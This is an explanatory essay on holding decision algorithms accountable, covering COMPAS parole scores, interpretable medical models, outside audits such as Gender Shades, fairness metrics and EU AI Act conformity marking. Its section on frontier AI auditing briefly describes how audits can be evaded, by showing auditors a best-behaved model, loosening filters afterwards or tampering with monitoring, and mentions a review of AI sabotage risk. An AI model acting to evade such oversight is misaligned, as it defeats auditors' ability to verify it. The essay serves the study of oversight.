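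Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how one such error helped to keep Glenn Rodríguez in prison. He had served 26 years in New York for taking part, at 16, in a robbery that left a man dead. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had broken no prison rule for a decade. An evaluator had answered yes to question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

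The weights were secret, so Rodríguez could not show from the formula that the answer mattered, and he compared his results with other prisoners' instead. One man's form matched his except for question 19. Another man's score had fallen from 8 to 1 after an evaluator changed that answer from yes to no. A prison official then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody reassessed him. In January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, and this time it granted parole. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) suggests that he might have gone home much earlier if he could have examined how COMPAS worked.

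Rudin treats the case as a typing error, but question 19 asks for an opinion, and evaluators seem to have applied it unevenly. Rodríguez found that some men with recent violence on their records had received a "no" on that question. A published formula would have shown him and the board how much one answer counted, so he would not have had to work it out himself, but it would not have made the prison correct the answer.

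The board in that case could overrule the score, but in 2025 ProPublica and Verite News reported that Louisiana had begun using risk scores to rule out large numbers of prisoners from parole automatically. One prisoner told the reporters that nobody inside knew how the scores worked. A Louisiana prisoner whose score is wrong may never get a hearing to dispute it.

### The model that learned asthma was protective

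A readable model revealed the misleading pattern among pneumonia patients with asthma. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A less accurate rule-based model trained on the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors on the project thought the pattern reflected the extra care asthmatics received.

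The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also survived because of extra care, for example, the network might send them home. They chose logistic regression instead, which was less accurate but let them correct the weight for asthma by hand.

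In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients and trained an additive model that was about as accurate as the best alternatives. It learned the same asthma pattern and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, probably for similar reasons. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and notes that the old rule-based model had not found the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. This supports Rudin's first premise, because anyone who used the rule-based model as a guide to the neural network would have caught the asthma problem but missed those for chest pain and heart disease.

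An additive model is a sum, so an expert can set the asthma term to zero, or make it raise the risk, without changing the other terms. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem, presumably because the model could learn the same pattern from related features. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests repairing the model by adding a missing feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the model would probably show asthma itself raising the risk.

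In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) made the first repair with a physician, setting the model's risk for asthmatics to average. They also noticed that the predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, and raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. This second change lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and produced two more false alarms among the 28 patients it affected.

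These repairs rest on medical judgement. Wang and colleagues say that the true risk for asthmatics may be higher than average, and that more experiments are needed. Testing on held-out cases would not show whether the repairs are right, because the asthma pattern is real in those records, and a model that keeps it may score slightly better than one that doctors have made safer. An insurer forecasting deaths would do better with the unrepaired model.

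### Labour, trade secrets and gaming

Building an interpretable model takes skilled people, because finding the best short list of rules or points table is a hard search problem and choosing meaningful factors requires knowledge of the field. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack such people, but argues that when the stakes are high, paying for their time costs less than using a flawed model.

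Checking a model also takes time. Wang and colleagues describe a physician and three researchers going through a model of sepsis in children, curve by curve. At high temperatures, the predicted risk had dips that biology could not explain. The team smoothed them out because a sick child whose temperature fell within a dip might not set off an alert. The physician accepted more false alarms in return for fewer missed cases.

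Experts can also disagree about how to repair a model. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a lending model that predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay. Two raised these people's scores, one wanted to ask finance experts first, and another kept the pattern. One of the two who raised the scores worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The editing tool keeps a history of every change, so a reviewer can at least see what people changed and the reasons they recorded.

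A company would struggle to charge for each prediction from a formula that fits on a card. Rudin considers this a major obstacle that only policy can remove, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She admits that applying her rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

Some companies, however, manage with less secrecy. According to Washington Monthly, the makers of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, let defendants inspect its code under a court order that protects the secret. The company claims 54% of the US market, and the developer says training and support are the key to the business. Showing the code to a few people doesn't make the model readable, but it weakens the claim that openness must ruin a company. By 2020 even the maker of COMPAS was trying to publish its model under a patent.

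Applicants who know how a model awards points can act to earn them. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement. Ana, for example, becomes a safer borrower by paying off debt. But she could also move a debt into her husband's name for a month. Designers can avoid factors that are easy to fake, though this may mean giving up some that predict well. Age and past convictions are much harder to manipulate, so gaming is a weaker objection in criminal justice than in lending.

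### Readable models that still fail

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 terms, far more than the seven or so things that Rudin says people can hold in mind at once. A doctor can check each curve but can hardly picture how they all combine. The same team's model of hospital readmissions used thousands of features. Rudin's partial answer is that a large set of rules can still give each person a short explanation.

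Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, share Rudin's view but concede that simple scores and rules may be too inaccurate for complex data. For images, Rudin suggests neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow partly because its head resembles another sparrow's head. People can follow the comparison but may not know which features the network uses to judge resemblance.

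Another compromise is to use a readable model for some cases and a black box for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) warns that the readable model may then decide cases from some demographic groups more often than cases from others.

Readable models can also repeat the faults of their data and designers. A readable score from 1928 counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" as evidence that someone would violate parole. Faults in the data are harder to see. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people with no new arrest but not to those who were arrested again, so its Broward County data included too many people who were arrested again. A rule list learned from such data might predict arrest too often, and reading the rules would not reveal the error. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou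 and colleagues, criticises researchers who use these data to show off new algorithms without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that data errors have affected transparent scores too, and that one such error led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. But they argue that errors are easier to find in simple models than in complicated ones. Openness can also help outsiders find faults in the data. In 2016 PredPol, a company whose software predicts where crimes will happen, published a general description of its algorithm. Independent researchers rebuilt it and showed that it would keep sending police to neighbourhoods already over-represented in police records, even if crime were spread evenly across the city.

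## Auditing by outsiders

The researchers who exposed the flaw in PredPol's algorithm did not work for the company. Supporters of outside audits think this independence matters more than an interpretable model, because the people who build a system are badly placed to find its faults and may not want to publicise them.

### The auditors' case

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not leaving developers to check their own systems. First, developers cannot foresee every way their system might do harm, and people in a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves. Second, developers want to release their products, so managers may press safety staff to check less or approve sooner. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a company certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure.

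An auditor can study a developer's confidential material and publish only the conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's finances. If the developer published everything, some details would help criminals or competitors, and most buyers could not judge the rest. An audit lets buyers share one expert examination instead of each attempting their own. A developer that spends more on safety can also use an audit to prove it, which matters when careless rivals make the same promises.

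Auditing does not require a simple model, since an auditor can compare a black box's errors across groups, as Krishnan proposed. An outsider can also choose a different standard from the maker's, as the Michigan researchers did when they rejected Epic's definition of sepsis.

### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal audit, a company's own staff check a system that their colleagues built. They can see everything and may be able to stop a bad release, but their employer decides what happens to the findings. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such audits independent enough to reassure people outside the company. In a commissioned audit, the company invites outsiders, usually pays them, and shows them confidential material on agreed terms. Adversarial auditors, such as the ProPublica journalists who investigated COMPAS, do not ask permission and can publish what they like. However,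 they generally have to work with what customers or the public can get, and they may breach a product's terms of service.

Auditors can examine a system's outputs, the model itself or the organisation around it:

| What auditors examine | What they need | A fault they might find | A fault they might overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Cases with known answers | More misses in one group than in another | The cause of those misses |
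| Model | Its inputs, its training data and what it predicts | A target that is a poor stand-in for the real aim | Staff who ignore correct alerts |
| Organisation | Records of decisions and interviews with staff | Managers who overrule safety staff | Errors in a model that nobody tested |

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of outputs, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that tests on the usual photographs missed errors, because about 80% of the people in one standard collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. So they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

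| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces, 2017 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2017 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2018 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would not have guessed that the products misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included people of many skin types. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. Poor photographs are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although some African parliaments had less uniform portraits than the Nordic ones.

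They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. All three soon released new versions. The last row of the table comes from August 2018, when Buolamwini and a colleague repeated the test. They also tested systems from two companies that the first audit had left out, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

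IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, but it may not explain the whole difference. Nobody had run the test on Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much companies were improving without the pressure of being named.

IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the outsiders' figure of about 17%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its software was more than 99% confident. Both figures may be correct, but a customer whose application uses every answer would see an error rate closer to the outsiders' figure.

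The improvements were also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that on a different set of faces, the gap in gender-guessing accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. But the audited companies still had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks, which suggests that they may have fixed only what auditors had publicly measured. Guessing someone's gender is also seldom a high-stakes decision, and progress on it is weak evidence of progress on tasks that can be high-stakes, such as matching a face to a suspect.

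### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

Counting errors reveals a problem but not its cause. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, traced one such problem to its source. They worked with a hospital that used a commercial algorithm, so they had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores. Their audit was independent, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

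**Criteria.** The algorithm helped choose patients for a programme that gives extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply tools like it to about 200 million people a year. At this hospital, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. Since the programme was meant for the people with the greatest needs, the researchers tested whether black and white patients with the same score were equally ill.

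**Data and tests.** The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. At the threshold for automatic entry, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of automatic entrants who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

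The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. But care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices are among the likely reasons. Accurate cost predictions would therefore understate how ill black patients were.

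**Report and repair.** Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training method but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Putting such a change into the product was still a goal when the paper came out. The repair had worked on past records but had not yet been shown to get more sick people into the programme.

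Neither of the approaches in the last two sections would reliably have caught this fault. The algorithm would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs, which is how the Society of Actuaries had compared ten such tools. A readable points score that predicted costs would have had the same bias, although someone reading it might have asked why a health programme was predicting costs.

Doctors did not correct much of the bias either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, barely more than the 18.3% expected if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

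Changing the target involved a trade-off. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% under the first model and 26.7% under the second. However, the patients whom the second model selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the first. A hospital might consider that a loss if it runs the programme mainly to save money, but not if it runs it to treat the sickest patients.

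### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a model misses 10% of ill people in one group and 15% in another. An auditor who checks a few cases from each group could easily fail to notice, or could see a difference that is only luck. Auditors usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and a 20% chance of overlooking a real one of the size they are looking for (80% power). The number of ill people they need in each group is then roughly

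*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%, while *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people.

All 680 must actually have the illness, so if 5% of patients have it, the auditor needs about 13,600 records from each group. If one group makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients, the hospital would need about 136,000 patient records in total.

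The number of records an auditor needs rises quickly as the gap between groups narrows. Telling a miss rate of 10% from one of 12% takes about 3,800 ill people per group, or nearly 77,000 records. Buolamwini and Gebru's collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, but a few dozen would probably have been enough to detect a gap as wide as Microsoft's.

A small audit that finds no difference between groups is weak evidence of fairness. With 100 ill people in each group, an auditor would detect a difference between rates of 10% and 15% only about one time in five. A company that wanted a clean report could get one without falsifying anything by commissioning a small audit.

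### When two fair measures conflict

Even with enough records, an auditor has to decide what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again, and tests it on 100 people from the north of the city and 100 from the south. Later, 50 of the northerners and 20 of the southerners are arrested again.

| | North | South, same threshold | South, stricter threshold |
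|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 | 3 |
| Share of those arrested again who had a flag | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Share of those not arrested again who had a flag | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Share of flags that were right | 80% | 50% | 80% |

With the same threshold for everyone, the tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which statisticians call equalised odds. But a flag is right 80% of the time for northerners and only 50% of the time for southerners, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on southerners.

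The court could require stronger evidence before flagging a southerner. Flags would then be equally reliable in both groups, which is a form of calibration. But among people who would not be arrested again, northerners would be more than five times as likely as southerners to be flagged.

The conflict comes from the arithmetic. If *r* is the share of a group arrested again, *c* the share of those people whom the tool flags, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags, then

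share of flags that are right = *rc* ÷ [*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*].

If *c* and *f* are the same for both groups but *r* differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool raises no false alarms. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes how this problem arose with COMPAS. ProPublica called the score discriminatory because it violated equalised odds, and the score's maker replied that it was calibrated. No imperfect score could have satisfied both measures while rearrest rates differed between the groups.

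A third measure compares how often each group gets the favourable result. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) cites the US guideline that no group's hiring rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. New York City's audit law for hiring software also compares selection rates. The court's tool fails the 80% standard with either threshold, because half of the northerners are not flagged, compared with 68% or 85% of the southerners.

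The choice of measure should depend on the decision. False alarms matter most to someone facing detention, while Obermeyer and colleagues chose a form of calibration because the health programme was supposed to reach the sickest patients. An auditor who tries several measures and reports the most favourable one can make many biased systems look fair, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions and measures before they see any results.

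None of these measures can detect a fault in the recorded outcomes. If police arrest people in the north for things they overlook in the south, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to the arrest records and still be unfair.

### Auditing a whole company

Gender Shades and the health-care study each examined products that did one narrow job. Auditors have since turned to general-purpose AI. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), for example, deals with agents built on large language models. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the US have found safety problems in new models, which developers then fixed before release. This resembles what happened with Gender Shades, but public accounts of such tests often omit the methods.

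Their own proposal applies to "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. It would not replace audits of a hospital's or a lender's software. But they argue that if that software runs on a frontier model, an audit of it is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A company might submit its best-behaved product while its staff use a riskier one internally. It might also loosen a safety filter a week after the auditors leave. Auditors should therefore state the conditions their findings depend on, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. This could settle arguments like the one over Ferrario's retrained triage system, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be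 for a finding to lapse.

The proposal has four assurance levels, which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, plus the company's own statements | Gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
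| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Repeats of the company's tests, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

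Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They say that one of the first audits to reach level 1 was one in which the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

The argument for audits starts from the claim that developers have reasons to hide faults, but the audits companies can get rely partly on trusting the developer. Auditors at level 1 take most of what a developer tells them on trust, and even at level 2 they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. These audits can catch carelessness, which may well be the more common problem, but a developer determined to hide something could probably pass.

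Audits also take time, and people keep using the product in the meantime. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the face-analysis software in April and May 2017, and the companies' names became public nine months later. Denying auditors access can add to the delay. Under the proposal, auditors denied access without good reason would draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of reaching none.

Several of the proposed safeguards for independence come from financial auditing. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and people moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, would have a cooling-off period. Payment could not depend on the result, though who should pay remains an open question. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. An oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation,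 as a US board has done for accountants since the Enron scandal.

Some of these rules will be hard to apply in such a small field. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees, but there may be too few frontier developers for an AI auditor to keep each client below that share. Many people who know enough to audit a frontier developer also own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading the audit, but would let shareholders join the team if they disclosed what they owned, because excluding them all could leave too few qualified people.

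## Certification and conformity marks

Most job applicants ranked by software will never read an audit report on it, and most employers who buy it could not judge one. A certification mark reduces the result of an assessment to a sign that anyone can recognise. The main argument for marks is economic and concerns what happens to good products when buyers cannot judge quality.

### Why good products may need a mark

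In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why it is hard to get a fair price for a good used car. Only the seller knows whether the car is sound, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on the market gets worse and buyers lower their offers further.

Suppose half the hiring tools on sale pick suitable candidates and half do little better than chance. A good tool is worth €100,000 to an employer and costs €80,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth €20,000 and costs €10,000. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, €60,000. Makers of good tools cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Employers then realise that only bad tools remain and offer no more than €20,000. Good tools go unsold, although both sides would have gained from a sale at €90,000.

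A mark can bring good tools back to the market if their makers can afford to earn it and the makers of bad tools cannot. If a marked tool sells for up to €100,000, the maker of a good tool can spend up to €20,000 per sale on earning the mark. But the maker of a bad tool would gain €80,000 per sale by getting the mark, so cheating has to cost more than that, or bad tools will get marked too. Some marks have in fact attracted worse sellers than average.

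Hiring software is harder for an employer to judge than a used car is for its buyer, because a car's faults usually show within months, whereas an employer never sees its rejected candidates at work. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) describes certifiers as "trust surrogates" because people rely on the institution behind the label instead of on the AI. Certification helps only if the institution is easier to judge than the software.

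### What a certificate covers

A certificate can apply to a product, an organisation's way of working or a person, and buyers can easily mistake one kind for another.

Product certification tests a particular system against a list of criteria. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX after analysing 38 standards, laws and guidelines. It divides trustworthiness into 139 objectives and gives 260 ways of showing that a system meets them. For example, one objective is to define how to measure performance. The applicant has to choose measures for each task, state the results it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justify its choices. The scheme has 36 objectives for reliability and 62 for human oversight, but its designers had left fairness and data privacy for a later stage, so a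 hiring tool could meet all 139 objectives and still favour men.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. A certificate shows that the organisation has suitable procedures, but not that any of its products is accurate. In one notorious case, a French company with a certified quality system sold breast implants containing industrial silicone. The certificate does not show compliance with the EU's AI Act either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

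Certificates for people are rarer in this field. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists EN 18274, a 2026 European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. A certificate based on it would show that an ethicist has certain skills, but an employer buying software would not know whether the developers had taken the ethicist's advice.

### A hiring tool on its way to a CE marking

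The CE mark on a toy or kettle is its maker's declaration that the product meets EU law. The AI Act extends this marking to high-risk AI systems. It is meant to keep systems below a minimum standard off the EU market. Providers need the mark to sell any high-risk system there, so unlike a voluntary label, it does not single out the better ones.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the rules that will apply to a company selling software for ranking job applicants. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them to a level it judges acceptable. The training data must represent the people the tool will rank, and the company must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. It may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias only if other data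 would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The tool must keep automatic logs, and recruiters must be able to understand its limits and overrule it.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The company must choose its measures and thresholds before the final tests and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions. In principle, a tool that overlooks 30% of suitable candidates could comply, if that level is "appropriate" for its purpose. A single threshold would hardly make sense in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but employers may be wrong to assume that a CE marking means high accuracy.

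Harmonised standards are supposed to make such vague requirements testable. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Companies do not have to follow them, but once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Regulators who disagree have to prove that the system falls short.

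The company also needs a quality management system with written policies on 13 subjects, including how it tests the software, how it handles changes and which managers are responsible for what. Before the sale, it compiles a technical file to show that the tool meets each requirement, and it must keep the file for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

For a hiring tool, the company then does the conformity assessment itself, by checking its quality management system and technical file against the Act. No outsider has to look at either before the tool goes on sale. The company signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the tool online. It also registers itself and the tool in an EU database. A public authority that uses the tool must register too, but a private employer need not.

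Once the tool is in use, the company must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the tool no longer complies, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool.

### Who may assess their own systems

Some providers need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises most of the rules, and the 2026 amendments clarified the rules for regulated products.

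| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit, benefits, courts and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that follow harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which standards are missing, or whose provider follows them only in part | A notified body |
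| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires |

The Commission can write its own specifications where standards are missing. If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Manufacturers whose product law lets them assess themselves may still do so, but only if they also follow standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Software that ranks emergency patients and is also a medical device goes through the procedure for medical devices. Notified bodies that already assess such products may assess the AI in them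 too, but they must apply for authorisation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

Most providers of systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit will therefore award themselves the CE marking. When a notified body takes part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters CE. A hiring tool will have the letters without a number, and few applicants or employers are likely to know that this means no notified body took part.

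Akerlof's argument requires cheating to be expensive, and under self-assessment that expense comes mostly from punishment. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act caps the fine for most breaches at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. If the maker of a bad hiring tool sells it to 50 employers a year at €100,000 each, its turnover is €5 million and its largest possible fine is €150,000. On the earlier figures, it would gain more than that by deceiving two customers. An order to withdraw the tool would probably deter the maker more, but a regulator would have to find the fault before issuing one.

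Without self-assessment, every hiring and lending tool would need a notified body, and good products could wait a long time for an assessor. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to these systems later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Regulators can also allow a system to be used before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives.

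### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed both 2025 deadlines in the European Parliament's timeline. The committee writing the standards gave the second deadline as August 2026 in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), but only one of the requested standards was ready by that later date.

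That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal. The standards for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development. The company with the hiring tool can now follow a harmonised standard for its quality management, but not for checking most features of the tool.

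The committee blamed technical complexity, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Its members come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers and consumer groups. Existing international work also did not cover some of the Act's requirements, according to adamleonsmith, a newsletter on AI standards.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins enough support in the public consultation can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but they could publish a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

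The EU also postponed the law. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the change on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 (a 16-month delay) to hiring tools and other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 (a 12-month delay) to AI in regulated products. The regulation cites the missing standards and guidance, and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. Starting on time would have risked significantly higher costs.

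A company that puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company selling to private employers could therefore avoid the duties by launching early and not significantly changing the design, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer.

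### What compliance costs, and whether to keep the duties

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. The organisation using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

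These figures look modest because they leave out most of the cost of building a quality management system from scratch. A study for the Commission estimated that building one costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. A start-up with one product could spend more on its management system than on the product. A company with 20 products would spend roughly €10,000 to €17,000 per product to build the system, and many large companies already have one they can adapt. The 2026 regulation lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Nobody has yet had to go through the whole procedure, so these estimates are rough.

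The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo had already argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she thinks the delay does nothing to fix that. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. She is largely right about the hiring tool, because the requirements on risk, data, logs, oversight and accuracy are almost unchanged and the company will still face them, 16 months later. Small companies do get some real relief, mainly through simpler paperwork.

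The case for keeping the duties is that they protect people who have no say in which software an employer or lender buys. CEN-CENELEC warns that failures and biased decisions can ruin lives and deny people essential services. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer group ANEC argued for clear requirements throughout its work on the quality management standard.

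The regulation attributes much of the unexpected burden to missing standards and slow national authorities, not to the duties themselves, which suggests another reply to Raposo. If so, finishing the standards would make compliance cheaper without weakening protection. Companies would probably spend less on lawyers, since they would no longer have to guess what counts as "appropriate" accuracy. But they would still have to do most of the work of collecting representative data and testing for bias, and a careful company presumably spends much of its money there.

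The finished standards could also be stricter or laxer than either side expects. The people who write them will decide much of what the Act's vague terms require in practice. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the drafting process is.

### What a label does to people's trust

Scharowski and colleagues studied how non-experts respond to the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation had developed for digital services. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, in a sample that matched census data, about six hypothetical uses of AI. Three had high stakes (medical diagnosis, loan approval and hiring) and three had low stakes (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison).

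The label made people trust the AI more and more willing to use it, whether the stakes were high or low. The effect was larger when the stakes were high, and people also wanted labels more then. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but it did less for worries about how well the AI worked. The interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. A CE marking on a hiring tool does not provide one when the tool's maker awards the marking to itself. The interviewees also pointed out that a criterion such as "fairness" can mean different things.

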